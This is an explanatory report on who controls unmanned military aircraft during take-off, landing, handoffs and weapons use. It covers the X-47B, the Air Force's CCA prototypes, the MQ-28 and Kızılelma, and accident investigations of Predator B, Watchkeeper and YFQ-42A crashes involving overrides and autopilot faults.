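On 14 May 2013, an X-47B took off by catapult from USS *George H.W. Bush* and made several low approaches to the ship. A mission operator on the carrier then passed control to another operator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River, Maryland, for the landing ashore. The Navy's account, NAVAIR's *A 'watershed event'*, described the transfer as seamless.

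The first landings on the carrier followed on 10 July. Tucker (2013), in *Talking to No One*, explains the part played by the landing signal officer, a pilot who stands beside the landing area and judges each approach. For the X-47B, the sequence was as follows:

1. The officer checked that his hand switch was sending the correct messages to the aircraft.
2. He took responsibility for the approach a little over a mile from the ship, although the aircraft still steered itself.
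3. When the mission operator announced the approach, he acknowledged it and pressed the switch, which sent the aircraft digital consent to land.
4. If the aircraft received no signal, it would break off the landing at 200 feet above the water and try again.
5. In the last three and a half seconds, the aircraft could no longer break off the landing by itself. Only the officer could order it to go around.

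Early in the approach, silence from the officer counts as a refusal, so a broken switch or a lost signal makes the aircraft go around safely. Once the officer has consented and the last few seconds have begun, the landing continues if the officer sends no further signal. At a plausible closing speed of 60 metres per second, an X-47B would cover 210 metres in those last seconds.

This arrangement is also the opposite of the F-16's, in which the ground-collision system takes control from the pilot at the last instant. The Navy presumably judged that a false alarm close to the deck was more dangerous than relying on the officer. His task suited a person well, because he could see the aircraft directly and had one simple decision to make. A remote pilot watching delayed video would be much less able to do it.

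Cmdr. Matt Pothier, who ran the Navy's school for these officers, argued for keeping them. He told Tucker that the Navy thought it could do without them when it introduced a new optical landing aid in the 1950s, but accidents rose dramatically and it brought them back. The example concerns crewed aircraft, and Tucker gives no accident figures. Still, it shows that a new landing aid can make a human check look unnecessary before anyone has tested landing without that check.

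The Navy had also rehearsed the landings with a pilot aboard in 2011, when an F/A-18D fighter used X-47B software to land on a carrier, according to Smithsonian magazine's *X-47 on Deck, Kind Of*. NASA and Boeing had also flown X-45A equipment in a piloted T-33 jet. A pilot on board can override a fault without a radio link, so such rehearsals test the landing software much better than they test remote override.

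Tucker mentions two successful carrier landings on 10 July. The aircraft broke off a third attempt that day after detecting a fault in a navigation computer, and diverted to an airfield ashore. This was a useful result because the aircraft found its own fault while it still had time to divert.

Carrier aircraft have since moved towards automatic taxiing, at least on land. AVweb's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Complete First Flight Of MQ-25A Stingray* reports that on the first flight of an operational MQ-25A, the Navy's unmanned tanker, the aircraft taxied, took off and landed autonomously under the control of a ground station. Carrier trials were still to come.

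### First flights of the CCA prototypes

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying unmanned jets to fly with crewed fighters. In June 2026, General Atomics and Anduril won production contracts for the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, respectively. Northrop Grumman paid for the YFQ-48A itself and had no CCA aircraft contract when it announced that jet's first flight in October 2026.

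The table compares their first flights and places them on the Turkish flight chart and the JARUS scale. The placements are interpretations of public statements, and neither the makers nor the Air Force have confirmed them.

| | YFQ-42A, August 2025 | YFQ-44A, October 2025 | YFQ-48A, announced October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Unclear | Software | Software |
| Take-off | Unclear, probably a remote pilot | Software | Software |
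| Landing | Unclear, probably a remote pilot | Software | Software |
| Maker's label | None found for the first flight | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Turkish flight chart (0–5) | 0 to 2, if a remote pilot flew it | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| JARUS scale (0–5) | 0 to 2, if a remote pilot flew it | 3, if someone was supervising | 3, if someone was supervising |

Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that testing of the YFQ-42A began in August 2025 and "has since included" autonomous take-off and landing. This wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that a remote pilot handled take-offs and landings at first.

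Anduril was more specific about the YFQ-44A. It delayed the first flight to get the software ready, because it wanted the aircraft to fly semi-autonomously rather than under a remote pilot. Jason Levin, a senior vice president at the company, said that this applied to every taxi and flight test and that there was "no operator with a stick and throttle" behind the scenes (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). The remaining uncertainty in the table is about taxiing. If a person approved each turn on the ground, as the X-47B's deck operator commanded each movement, level 4 of the Turkish chart would fit better than level 5.

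Defense Daily's *Talon Blue Debuts In Autonomous Flight From Mojave* quotes Northrop Grumman as calling the YFQ-48A's flight "fully autonomous", including the taxi, take-off, manoeuvres in the air and landing. The company's list begins at taxi, but Szondy (2026), in *Blue Talon packs high-level stealth in low-cost Loyal Wingman*, makes the stronger claim that there was "zero pilot input" from engine start, although someone probably gave the order to go.

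### Why the same kind of flight gets different labels

The YFQ-44A and YFQ-48A may have divided the work between human and software in nearly the same way on their first flights. Anduril's term "semi-autonomous" distinguishes its aircraft from a remotely piloted one, while Northrop Grumman's "fully autonomous" indicates that software flew every phase. Both terms can describe an aircraft that software flies throughout while a person supervises.

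The Air Force adds to the confusion by using "semi-autonomous" to describe the aircraft's role. AVweb's *Northrop Talon Blue Makes First Autonomous Flight* notes that the service designated the YFQ-48A a semi-autonomous prototype in December 2025, ten months before the company announced its fully autonomous flight. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* explains that CCA are semi-autonomous because they operate under human oversight, with a person "in the loop for all critical decisions". That description mostly concerns the mission, so it doesn't conflict with software doing the take-off. The Pentagon's weapons directive uses the word differently, for weapons whose targets a person has selected.

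Commercial interests could also affect the choice of words. A company without a production contract has a reason to make its first flight sound advanced, while one already in the programme has a reason to use the Air Force's term. Neither label shows who could have stopped the take-off or whether anyone had to.

Most public accounts of these flights come from the makers or the Air Force, which seldom report interventions or failed handoffs. They could call a flight a successful autonomous flight in a press release whether the supervisor corrected the aircraft five times or nobody touched the controls. A crash is harder to leave out, as with the YFQ-42A lost in April 2026. To assess smaller failures, an outsider would need to know how many times a person tried to take control, why, and how long it took.

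After the X-45A and X-47B, an automatic flight from taxi to landing is weak evidence of progress in combat autonomy. Software was already controlling the X-45A on the ground and in the air more than twenty years before the YFQ-48A flew. The newer aircraft may be cheaper or more capable, but the newer element in the CCA tests is the separate software that turns tactical orders into manoeuvres.

### Separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy

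Flight autonomy keeps an aircraft flying safely, including during take-off and landing, while mission autonomy works out how to carry out a tactical order. The Air Force wants to be able to buy the two from different companies. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) provides a common way to connect them, so that mission software can be "decoupled" from a particular vehicle, Air Force Times reports. In outline, an order passes through the aircraft like this:

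1. A person sends an order, such as to search an area.
2. The mission software works out a route, manoeuvres and sensor tasks.
3. The A-GRA connection carries the resulting commands to the aircraft's own systems.
4. The flight software moves the control surfaces and adjusts the engine, and data about the aircraft goes back to the mission software.

In February 2026, General Atomics flew a YFQ-42A with mission software from Collins Aerospace. After the autonomy mode was enabled from a console on the ground, a human operator sent mission-level commands for more than four hours. General Atomics said the aircraft followed them accurately.

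Unlike in the X-45A's transfer to Seattle, the same ground team could stay in charge during this handoff while another company's software took over the manoeuvres. The four-hour flight suggests that the connection between the two kinds of software was stable. It is weaker evidence about override, because neither Taylor nor Air Force Times reports how often the operator changed an order or whether anyone switched the mode off at a difficult moment.

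Separating the mission software from the flight software gives the operator several ways to intervene. If the aircraft were heading for closed airspace, the operator could send a new tactical order, but this would work only if the mission software interpreted it correctly and responded. If the mission software was the problem, switching it off would be more reliable, provided the flight software then did something safe, such as circling. A direct command for a new heading would give the operator more precise control. The last two methods need to bypass the mission software, or a fault in it could block them.

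The flight software may also have to override the mission software. If the mission software commands a steep descending turn that would fly the aircraft into a hillside, the flight software should reject the command, as the FATE aircraft would have done. But the person who gave the order needs to know it was rejected. Otherwise a mission leader might believe the aircraft is moving to protect the formation when it is flying straight on.

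Designers face a similar choice with weapons, where either the mission software or the aircraft's own weapons system can check for human consent. Putting the check in the weapons system seems safer because it can remain in place when the software supplier changes, whereas every supplier of mission software would have to write the check correctly. The weapons system would still need to confirm that the person had approved the current target and not an earlier one.

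Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, wants the Air Force to be able to install the best algorithms quickly from any supplier. This is a strong argument for A-GRA, since the Air Force would otherwise depend on one company for upgrades. But a shared interface doesn't guarantee that software from different suppliers will behave the same way. Two suppliers could interpret "defend the formation" differently even if both send valid commands to the aircraft.

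The Air Force chose six companies in June 2026 to compete to supply the mission software and plans to select one by summer 2027, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). Six suppliers and two production aircraft make 12 possible combinations. A successful override in one combination would be only partial evidence that an override would work in the other 11, so testers should repeat the tests whenever a supplier or a major software version changes.

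### Orders from a fighter cockpit

An operator at a ground console can concentrate on the unmanned aircraft, but a mission leader in a single-seat fighter also has their own aircraft to fly. Lockheed Martin demonstrated the basic arrangement in 2025, when an F-22 pilot used a cockpit interface to direct an unmanned aircraft through a mission (Smith, *Lockheed Demonstrates F-22 Control of Airborne Drone*). New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* classed the pilot as on the loop.

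In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A. According to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the pilot sent broad orders and the aircraft's software worked out how to carry them out, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, the player who calls the plays in American football. The comparison describes the division of work quite well, although a human team-mate is better than the software at noticing when an order makes no sense.

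Singsit (2026) points out in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that the Air Force did not disclose the specific manoeuvres, simulated tasks or software involved. The test shows that a CCA can receive and respond to orders from a fighter, but it is hard to tell how difficult those orders were, because "turn left and hold" and "intercept that aircraft" would both count as high-level directives.

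It's also unclear how the F-22 pilot received control. A ground crew may have handed over the whole unmanned aircraft after take-off and taken it back for landing. Or the crew may have stayed responsible for flight safety throughout and let the F-22 pilot command only the mission software. The second arrangement is plausible for a first test with this aircraft, and it would suit A-GRA, which separates flight safety from mission software. It would also mean that the F-22 pilot wasn't the only person able to stop the unmanned aircraft.

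That distinction matters in disputes like the one the Turkish override clause leaves unresolved. Under a full handoff, if the YFQ-44A ran low on fuel during an interception, the ground crew might need the F-22 pilot's agreement to bring it home. Under divided control, they could order it home immediately, but the pilot might lose protection without warning. ExecutiveGov names six organisations that took part in the demonstration but doesn't describe a rule for such a conflict.

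Stassis reports that, in separate weapons work, the YFQ-44A carried out a live-fire test against a simulated target at Edwards Air Force Base in July 2026, but does not specify who approved the shot. That month the Air Force also practised turning the aircraft round between flights at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Crews refuelled them, loaded inert air-to-air missiles and relaunched the aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026).

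Quick turnarounds add a handoff that first flights usually do not involve. After landing, the ground crew have to approach an aircraft whose software may still control the engine and brakes, then hand control back once they have moved away. When the aircraft carries live missiles, they need a reliable way to confirm that it will not move or activate a weapon while they are beside it. An operational-testing team observed the July exercise and collected data. If the Air Force publishes the results, they could provide a more independent check than the makers' announcements.

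### Australia, Turkey and the X-62A

In December 2025, Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a jet target with an air-to-air missile while two crewed aircraft shared the work of controlling the attack. By Boeing's account, an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft took charge of the MQ-28 after take-off, while an F/A-18F fighter tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 moved into position and fired after the E-7A operator gave permission.

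The person who gave consent was therefore in a different aircraft from the people tracking the target. The E-7A operator wasn't flying a fighter and could give the decision more attention, but depended on the fighter's data being correct and current. If the fighter crew had noticed a mistake after the operator gave consent, they would have needed a way to cancel it themselves or a very fast connection to the operator.

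The MQ-28 later flew with American and allied aircraft in Valiant Shield, an exercise in the Pacific from 22 June to 1 July 2026. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* names eight types of aircraft that took part with it, including fighters and radar aircraft. The exercise tested the MQ-28 alongside a more realistic mix of aircraft, but the public account does not include the number of handoffs or interventions.

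In November 2025, the Turkish manufacturer Baykar reported that its unmanned Kızılelma had tracked a jet-powered target with its own radar and hit it with a Gökdoğan air-to-air missile. When the unmanned aircraft supplies the radar picture as well as the missile, anyone supervising the attack may have only the aircraft's own data to check its decision against. F-16s flew with the Kızılelma during the test, and a crewed fighter could provide a separate check if it also tracked the target. Without that check, a supervisor with a veto is much more likely to stop a poor decision than to catch a false radar track.

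Unlike these aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 formerly known as VISTA, carries safety pilots who can override its software. In 2023, software flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and DARPA later reported that the safety pilots had not needed to switch it off during those fights. In an earlier test described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the safety pilot gave up control and an onboard computer landed the aircraft.

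This is one of the few test programmes that published its number of takeovers, which was zero. The figure is encouraging, but it covers only the dogfights. Like the carrier rehearsals with a pilot aboard, the dogfights also don't show whether a remote supervisor could have intervened in time. Having someone aboard is an advantage in early tests because engineers can try software they wouldn't yet trust in an empty aircraft.

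### Emerald Flag and control between services

By early December 2026, the Air Force was ready to try its CCA in a larger group. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise that focuses on communications and command networks, according to *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). Trevithick and Altman thought crewed aircraft had surely accompanied the CCA, partly because US aviation rules restrict where unmanned aircraft may fly.

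Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, had said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of a complete CCA operation. The aircraft would also join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive mission. Some of his questions were basic, such as whether the radio worked and whether "the button I push to say 'target'" did what it should.

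Basic checks like these are useful because a handoff can fail even when the autonomy software works. A mission leader might press the correct button and get no confirmation, or two leaders might each believe the other has control. These failures are more likely with several aircraft and a busy radio network than in a carefully arranged flight with one fighter and one CCA.

The exercise could also help the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps with a longer-term plan to pass control of their unmanned aircraft to one another. An Air Force fighter pilot might, for example, take over a Navy CCA launched from a carrier, then return it to the ship for landing. Compatible radios and software would make the transfer possible, but the services would also have to agree on whether the Navy could recall the aircraft during an attack the Air Force pilot had approved.

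## Accident investigations of take-off automation, handoffs and overrides

In April 2006, a pilot moved control of an unmanned Predator B from one console to another in the same control station, and the aircraft's engine stopped within seconds. The US Air Force flies the same type as the MQ-9 Reaper. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it to watch the Mexican border. Its maker, General Atomics, supplied the pilots.

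### A fuel lever in the wrong position

The control station at Sierra Vista, Arizona, had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. One lever did a different job on each console, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007).

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
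|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine runs | Iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Iris locks |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the air | Iris closes |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle position, which would shut off the fuel if control of the aircraft passed to their console.

Before the flight, the first console had failed to connect to the aircraft. A technician swapped its processor cards with those of the second console, and the aircraft took off about two hours late. At about 3:30 a.m., the first console froze. The pilot told the agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the control station. The pilot then checked that the ignition was "hot" and that the stability system was on.

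Those are the first two items on the checklist for switching consoles. The third is "STOP & FEATHER - Match", which means setting the fuel lever on the new console to the same position as on the old one. The pilot later said that he had been in a hurry. He didn't use the checklist and never moved the lever. Recordings give the times of what followed:

- 03:32:57: control passes to the second console.
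- 03:32:58: the lever is in the stop position.
- 03:33:01: a warning of engine failure appears on a lower display.
- 03:35:03: the station loses all data from the aircraft.

The crew therefore had about two minutes to move the lever forward and restart the engine. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, the second console was working throughout, and the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. But the camera console's main screen didn't show engine data, and the station used the same warning tone for every fault. The technician heard the tone and thought it meant they had lost the satellite link.

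The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. He and the technician thought the second console had frozen too, so they switched off the ground transmitter to start the aircraft's lost-link procedure. They expected it to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored route until someone could reconnect.

That removed the only practical way to restart the engine, though it would have been a reasonable response to two frozen consoles. The aircraft could follow a route by itself but couldn't reopen its fuel valve, and it had switched off its satellite link to save battery power. It glided below the transmitter's line of sight and hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

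The procedure might have surprised the crew even with the engine running, since an earlier pilot had set its initial altitude to 9,000 feet.

### Why the checklist was a weak safeguard

The Safety Board listed the probable causes as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. The border agency had approved him to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the control station. Contributing factors included repeated, unresolved console failures, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight by the agency.

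The pilot's experience makes the mistake easier to understand. He had flown the earlier Predator A for 519 hours and the Predator B for only 27, and the Predator A's console has no such lever to match. He had not completed the training modules on handovers. The checklist also called for a second pilot in the other seat, who could have noticed the lever.

A checklist is a weak safeguard for a job that people do mostly when something else has just failed, although it is fair to blame the missed step. The Safety Board acknowledged this weakness when it wrote in its letter that giving one lever two functions could create an unsafe condition. It reported a proposal to block the transfer whenever the levers did not match, but could not assess the change because the agency and General Atomics had not released the design details.

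A lock like that would probably have saved the aircraft. Pilots would also need a way to bypass it, because a frozen console might report its own lever positions wrongly. Alternatively, the aircraft could keep its current fuel setting after a transfer until the pilot deliberately moved the lever. NATO's airworthiness code of 2009 later required matching settings in the two stations, but that requirement only helps if something reliably checks that the settings match.

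A more recent accident in England shows that the problem can also affect small aircraft and involve controls other than fuel levers. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme, describes a small civilian drone that came within range of a second pilot's controller during flights near a hospital in Coventry. Coming within range cut power to the drone's motors and disabled its emergency parachute, and the drone fell from 60 metres.

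A fighter cockpit that directs an unmanned jet is unlikely to have a fuel lever for it, but its software settings may well differ from the ground station's. The ground crew might have set weapon release to require consent, while the cockpit defaults to a ten-second veto window. If the aircraft adopts the cockpit's setting at the handoff, the mission leader could permit an attack by staying silent. The aircraft at Nogales began to lose height, but a change in the weapons rule might have no visible effect until the aircraft announced an attack.

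### The Watchkeeper's master override

The engine shutdown at Nogales was unintentional, but in two British accidents the crews deliberately switched off protections that they thought were getting in the way.

Watchkeeper is a propeller-driven reconnaissance aircraft that the British Army flew from a ground station. It weighs up to 500 kilograms and automates every phase from engine start to engine cut. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains that the onboard computer has full authority over the flying controls, so the crew can move them only by sending it commands. The computer can also abort a landing by itself.

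The first of the two aircraft, WK031, was returning to West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014 with thunderstorms forecast. The civilian crew worried that the laser altimeters would give false readings over the wet runway and trigger an unnecessary abort. They selected an override for differences in altitude readings, then a "master override" that disabled every automatic abort.

The computer on Watchkeeper WK031 registered a touchdown in turbulence while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. It pushed the nose down, as it would to slow the aircraft after landing, and the aircraft flew into the ground. FlightGlobal reports from the official *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) that the system indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed. They learned of the accident from a "crash" call on the tower's radio frequency, then tried to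 cut the engine, which had no effect.

A year later, on 2 November 2015, an army crew tried to land WK006 at Boscombe Down with cloud down to 100 feet. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes three attempts. The crew used the narrower altitude override on the first, as their reference cards instructed, but the aircraft aborted that attempt and the second. After discussing the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, the crew selected the master override for the third.

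Watchkeeper has no switch on its main wheels that closes when they take the aircraft's weight. Its maker, Thales, told investigators that rough landing strips would break one. Software instead works out from height and acceleration whether the aircraft has landed, and on the third approach it got this wrong in several steps:

1. The two laser altimeters picked up reflections from the cloud, and both gave a height of less than a metre.
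2. The aircraft pitched down to get back to its planned approach path, and the computer took the change in acceleration for a touchdown.
3. It then registered a bounce back into the air. Normally it would have waited a few seconds for another touchdown, then aborted the landing and gone round again.
4. With the master override on, it stayed in its approach mode. When the vertical acceleration settled, it concluded that the aircraft was on the ground.
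5. It lowered the nose to put weight on the nosewheel, and the aircraft hit the runway about 35 degrees nose-down.

The Register gives the aircraft's altitude when this happened as 22 feet in one passage and 325 feet in another. The higher figure fits better with the altimeters reading cloud, since the cloud base was at 100 feet.

The inquiry panel found that flawed software logic was a cause of the accident. It also criticised the fact that the computer did not compare the laser readings with height from air pressure or GPS, either of which could have shown that the aircraft was well above the ground. The panel had specific orders to look for similarities with WK031, whose inquiry report did not come out until nine months after WK006 crashed.

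### An override that left the machine in control

With the "master override" on, the computer kept flying the aircraft but could no longer abort the landing by itself, although the term suggests that the crew took control. Only the crew could now order an abort, and most of what they knew about the aircraft's height came from the same computer that had misread it.

Their choice to use the override is understandable. The altimeters did give false readings in these conditions, a storm was coming in 2014, and in 2015 the aircraft had already aborted two landings. An aircraft can't go round forever, and in bad weather a protection that keeps triggering may itself become dangerous. Removing the override altogether would therefore go too far.

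The master override was too broad. The crews doubted the altitude readings, but the override also removed the abort that would normally have followed WK006's false bounce. A better design would let crews cancel one check for one approach and show them which protections remained. It might also require a height reading from a different source before the computer could register a landing.

A combat jet is faster and heavier than a Watchkeeper and usually has brakes, so the heights and distances in these accidents don't apply to it, but the design problem does. A jet's software also has to detect whether the wheels are on the ground, because a command that is correct on the runway can be disastrous in the air. A UAV pilot whose jet returns with little fuel could face the same pressure to force a landing.

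### Cutting the engine of an aircraft that was recovering

Watchkeeper's software made the opposite mistake on 13 June 2018. WK050 touched down too far along the runway at West Wales Airport and veered to the right, but the computer did not detect the landing. Near the end of the runway, it aborted the landing and increased engine power, and the aircraft climbed away. At 40 feet, the pilot cut the engine. The aircraft glided across a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond its landing point.

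Investigators concluded that the "pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident", according to BBC coverage quoted in UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*. If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have finished its automatic go-around and could have tried to land again. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) wrongly says that the go-around would have succeeded if the crew had taken control.

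Stopping the engine might have been sensible a few seconds earlier, when the aircraft was running off course towards the end of the runway. The pilot may have decided to stop the engine then but pressed the control too late, or may not have realised that the aircraft was flying again. Faster controls would help with the first problem, and a clear "airborne, going around" message would help with the second. The Ministry of Defence (2019) redacted parts of the report to protect relations with allies and the contractor's commercial interests, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the system's design.

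WK050 is the strongest evidence in this section that human override does not always add safety. The accident also involved a human error that better information might have prevented, because the software had made the first mistake and then started a manoeuvre the pilot had not ordered. The simulator meta-analysis discussed earlier found that the more automated a system is, the worse people tend to cope when it fails. In this accident, the pilot also had to recognise that the automation had started to recover.

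The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* describes a crash in August 2006, when a pilot in Nevada meant to retract a Predator's landing gear but pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. NATO's code requires two distinct actions to terminate a flight. Cutting the only engine at 40 feet has much the same result, so it deserves similar protection.

Guards and delays can make an emergency control less useful, and a control that fails is worse. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, records the loss of control of an unmanned Alauda Airspeeder prototype at Goodwood in England in July 2019. The remote pilot activated a kill switch that should have ended the flight immediately, but it had no effect and the aircraft climbed. Designers therefore have to make the control difficult to use by mistake without adding parts or steps that could stop it working. On a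 jet, it should probably also behave differently on the runway and in the air.

### The YFQ-42A's autopilot

The accident most closely related to combat autonomy also has the least public detail. At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the CCA prototypes, crashed shortly after taking off from a General Atomics airport in the California desert. No one was injured, but the aircraft was a total loss.

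General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the accident to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". General Atomics changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the fix. Flights resumed on 20 May after a pause of just over six weeks, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026).

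In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), company president David Alexander said the autopilot was a new design for an aircraft that turns hard and pulls high g-forces. General Atomics' standard autopilot, used on its slower surveillance aircraft, has flown about 700,000 sorties, while the new one had flown "like 43 flights".

The standard autopilot's long record gives little assurance about the new software, which does a different job. Forty-three flights are also very few. A fault that occurs on average once in a thousand flights has only about a 4 percent chance of appearing in 43. The crash may mean that this fault was fairly common, or that the testers met a rare one early by chance.

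### How a wrong weight or balance can cause a crash

Trimble describes the new software as a "non-linear inversion autopilot". Broadly, an autopilot of this kind uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from a desired motion, such as a certain rate of nose rise, to the movement of the control surfaces that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or centre of gravity, the calculated movement will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

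General Atomics has not published the size of the error, so this example uses made-up figures to show why it could matter. Suppose a 4,000-kilogram jet has its centre of gravity 10 centimetres from where the software places it. In level flight the wings produce about 39 kilonewtons of lift, so the software's estimate of the turning force on the aircraft is off by 39 × 0.1, or 3.9 kilonewton-metres. If the jet's resistance to pitching is 10,000 kilogram-square-metres, which is a fair guess, the nose would start to swing without any command, accelerating at about 22 degrees per second squared.

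Sensors would detect the swing and the autopilot would normally correct much of it. Just after take-off, though, the aircraft is slow, so its controls are less effective, and it has very little height to lose.

An error in weight makes the calculated take-off speed wrong. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft 10 percent heavier than the weight its software uses needs about 5 percent more speed to fly. If the software is set to raise the nose at 70 metres per second, the aircraft needs about 73.

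The company's wording doesn't make clear what went wrong inside the autopilot. The autopilot may have calculated the aircraft's weight and balance incorrectly, or it may have had the right values and used them to calculate the wrong commands. Measuring weight and balance more accurately before take-off would help only in the first case.

### Why a health check can pass

In the Turkish charts, the crew checks the aircraft's systems before handing control to the machine for take-off. A typical health check might confirm that the computers are running, the sensors respond, the control surfaces move and every value is within its permitted range. An aircraft could pass this check with the wrong weight in its software, because 4,000 and 4,400 kilograms might both be permitted values.

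Duplicate components don't necessarily help. Two computers with the same software will produce the same wrong answer, just as WK006's two altimeters both indicated that it was less than a metre from the ground. Every part of a system can work as designed and still use a wrong measurement. Janes reported that another Watchkeeper stalled and crashed in February 2017 after ice in its airspeed probe disrupted its flight controls.

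Catching the error requires an independent check. Before take-off, scales under the wheels could measure both weight and balance. If the nosewheel is 4 metres in front of the main wheels and carries 10 percent of the weight, the centre of gravity is 0.4 metres in front of the main wheels. An error of 10 centimetres would change the nosewheel's share to 7.5 or 12.5 percent, which is easy to measure. During the take-off roll, software could compare the actual acceleration with the expected one and abort if the aircraft seemed too heavy, although this would be little help in checking its balance.

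Neither test would catch software that mishandles correct values. To find that kind of fault, engineers need to run the autopilot in simulation with many combinations of fuel and weapons, including slightly wrong ones, and see whether it still flies safely.

### Whether anyone could have intervened

On the day of the crash, a company spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended", according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). He didn't name the safeguards, which could have been a rule that kept people away from the runway, a command that ended the flight, or something else.

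Whether a person could have saved the aircraft is unclear from published accounts, which omit who was supervising, how long the problem was visible, and whether anyone sent a command. If the first sign of trouble came when the aircraft could no longer stop on the runway, the manual abort in NATO's code would have been no use, and the supervisor would have needed another way to control the aircraft in the air.

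A supervisor might not have been able to bypass the faulty calculation. The YFQ-42A's software limits the commands that reach its control surfaces so that they don't overstress the aircraft. If a supervisor's command to climb or level the wings passed through the same faulty calculation, the aircraft could have received it correctly and still made the wrong movement. A useful override would need a simpler backup control law that didn't depend on the suspect values. No public evidence shows whether the YFQ-42A had one.

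Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the autopilot is part of flight autonomy, so the accident also shouldn't count against mission autonomy. An unmanned fighter with very capable mission software can still crash because its weight was miscalculated.

Col. Helfrich of the CCA programme said the response to the crash supported the Air Force's policy of taking risks in testing so that it takes fewer in operations. This policy is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft flying over empty desert. It works only if the tests cover the conditions that crews will meet later, including the changes in a combat jet's weight and balance as it burns fuel or releases missiles.

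### The overrides that leave no accident report

We can't tell from these accidents whether aircraft crash more often when people land them or when software does. Five of Britain's 54 Watchkeepers had crashed by 2019, but that is a share of the fleet, not a rate per landing. Watchkeeper also lands automatically, so there are no manual landings to compare. A fair comparison would need the number of landings under each method, with similar aircraft, runways and weather.

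Judging overrides is harder still, because investigators usually see only the ones that failed. Suppose UAV pilots override the software 200 times. In 20 cases they save an aircraft that would have crashed, in 2 they crash a healthy one, and in the other 178 they make no difference. The pilots prevented 18 more crashes than they caused, but an archive of accident reports would contain only the 2 crashes they caused.

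The bias also works against software. If WK050's pilot had left the engine alone, the automatic go-around would probably have appeared only in a maintenance log. It became famous because a human interrupted it and an accident followed, but there must be many successful go-arounds that nobody outside the programme has heard of.

A footnote in the National Transportation Safety Board's 2007 letter on the Nogales crash describes a successful recovery of the kind that accident records usually miss. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew flying an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, switched operating positions and accidentally cut off the fuel, but they restarted the engine and avoided a crash. If anyone had treated this near miss as seriously as a crash, General Atomics might have changed the consoles before the border agency's pilot used one.

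A record of near misses is useful only if it includes enough detail. The log of console failures at the Sierra Vista control station listed 16 involving the lost aircraft since December 2005, but it contained no supporting data on why they had happened. Investigators couldn't reproduce the failures when they tested the station three weeks after the crash. For overrides, a good log would record who acted, what they saw, what the aircraft was about to do and what it did next. Engineers could then replay the flight in a simulator without the override and estimate whether the person had saved the aircraft, endangered it or made no difference.
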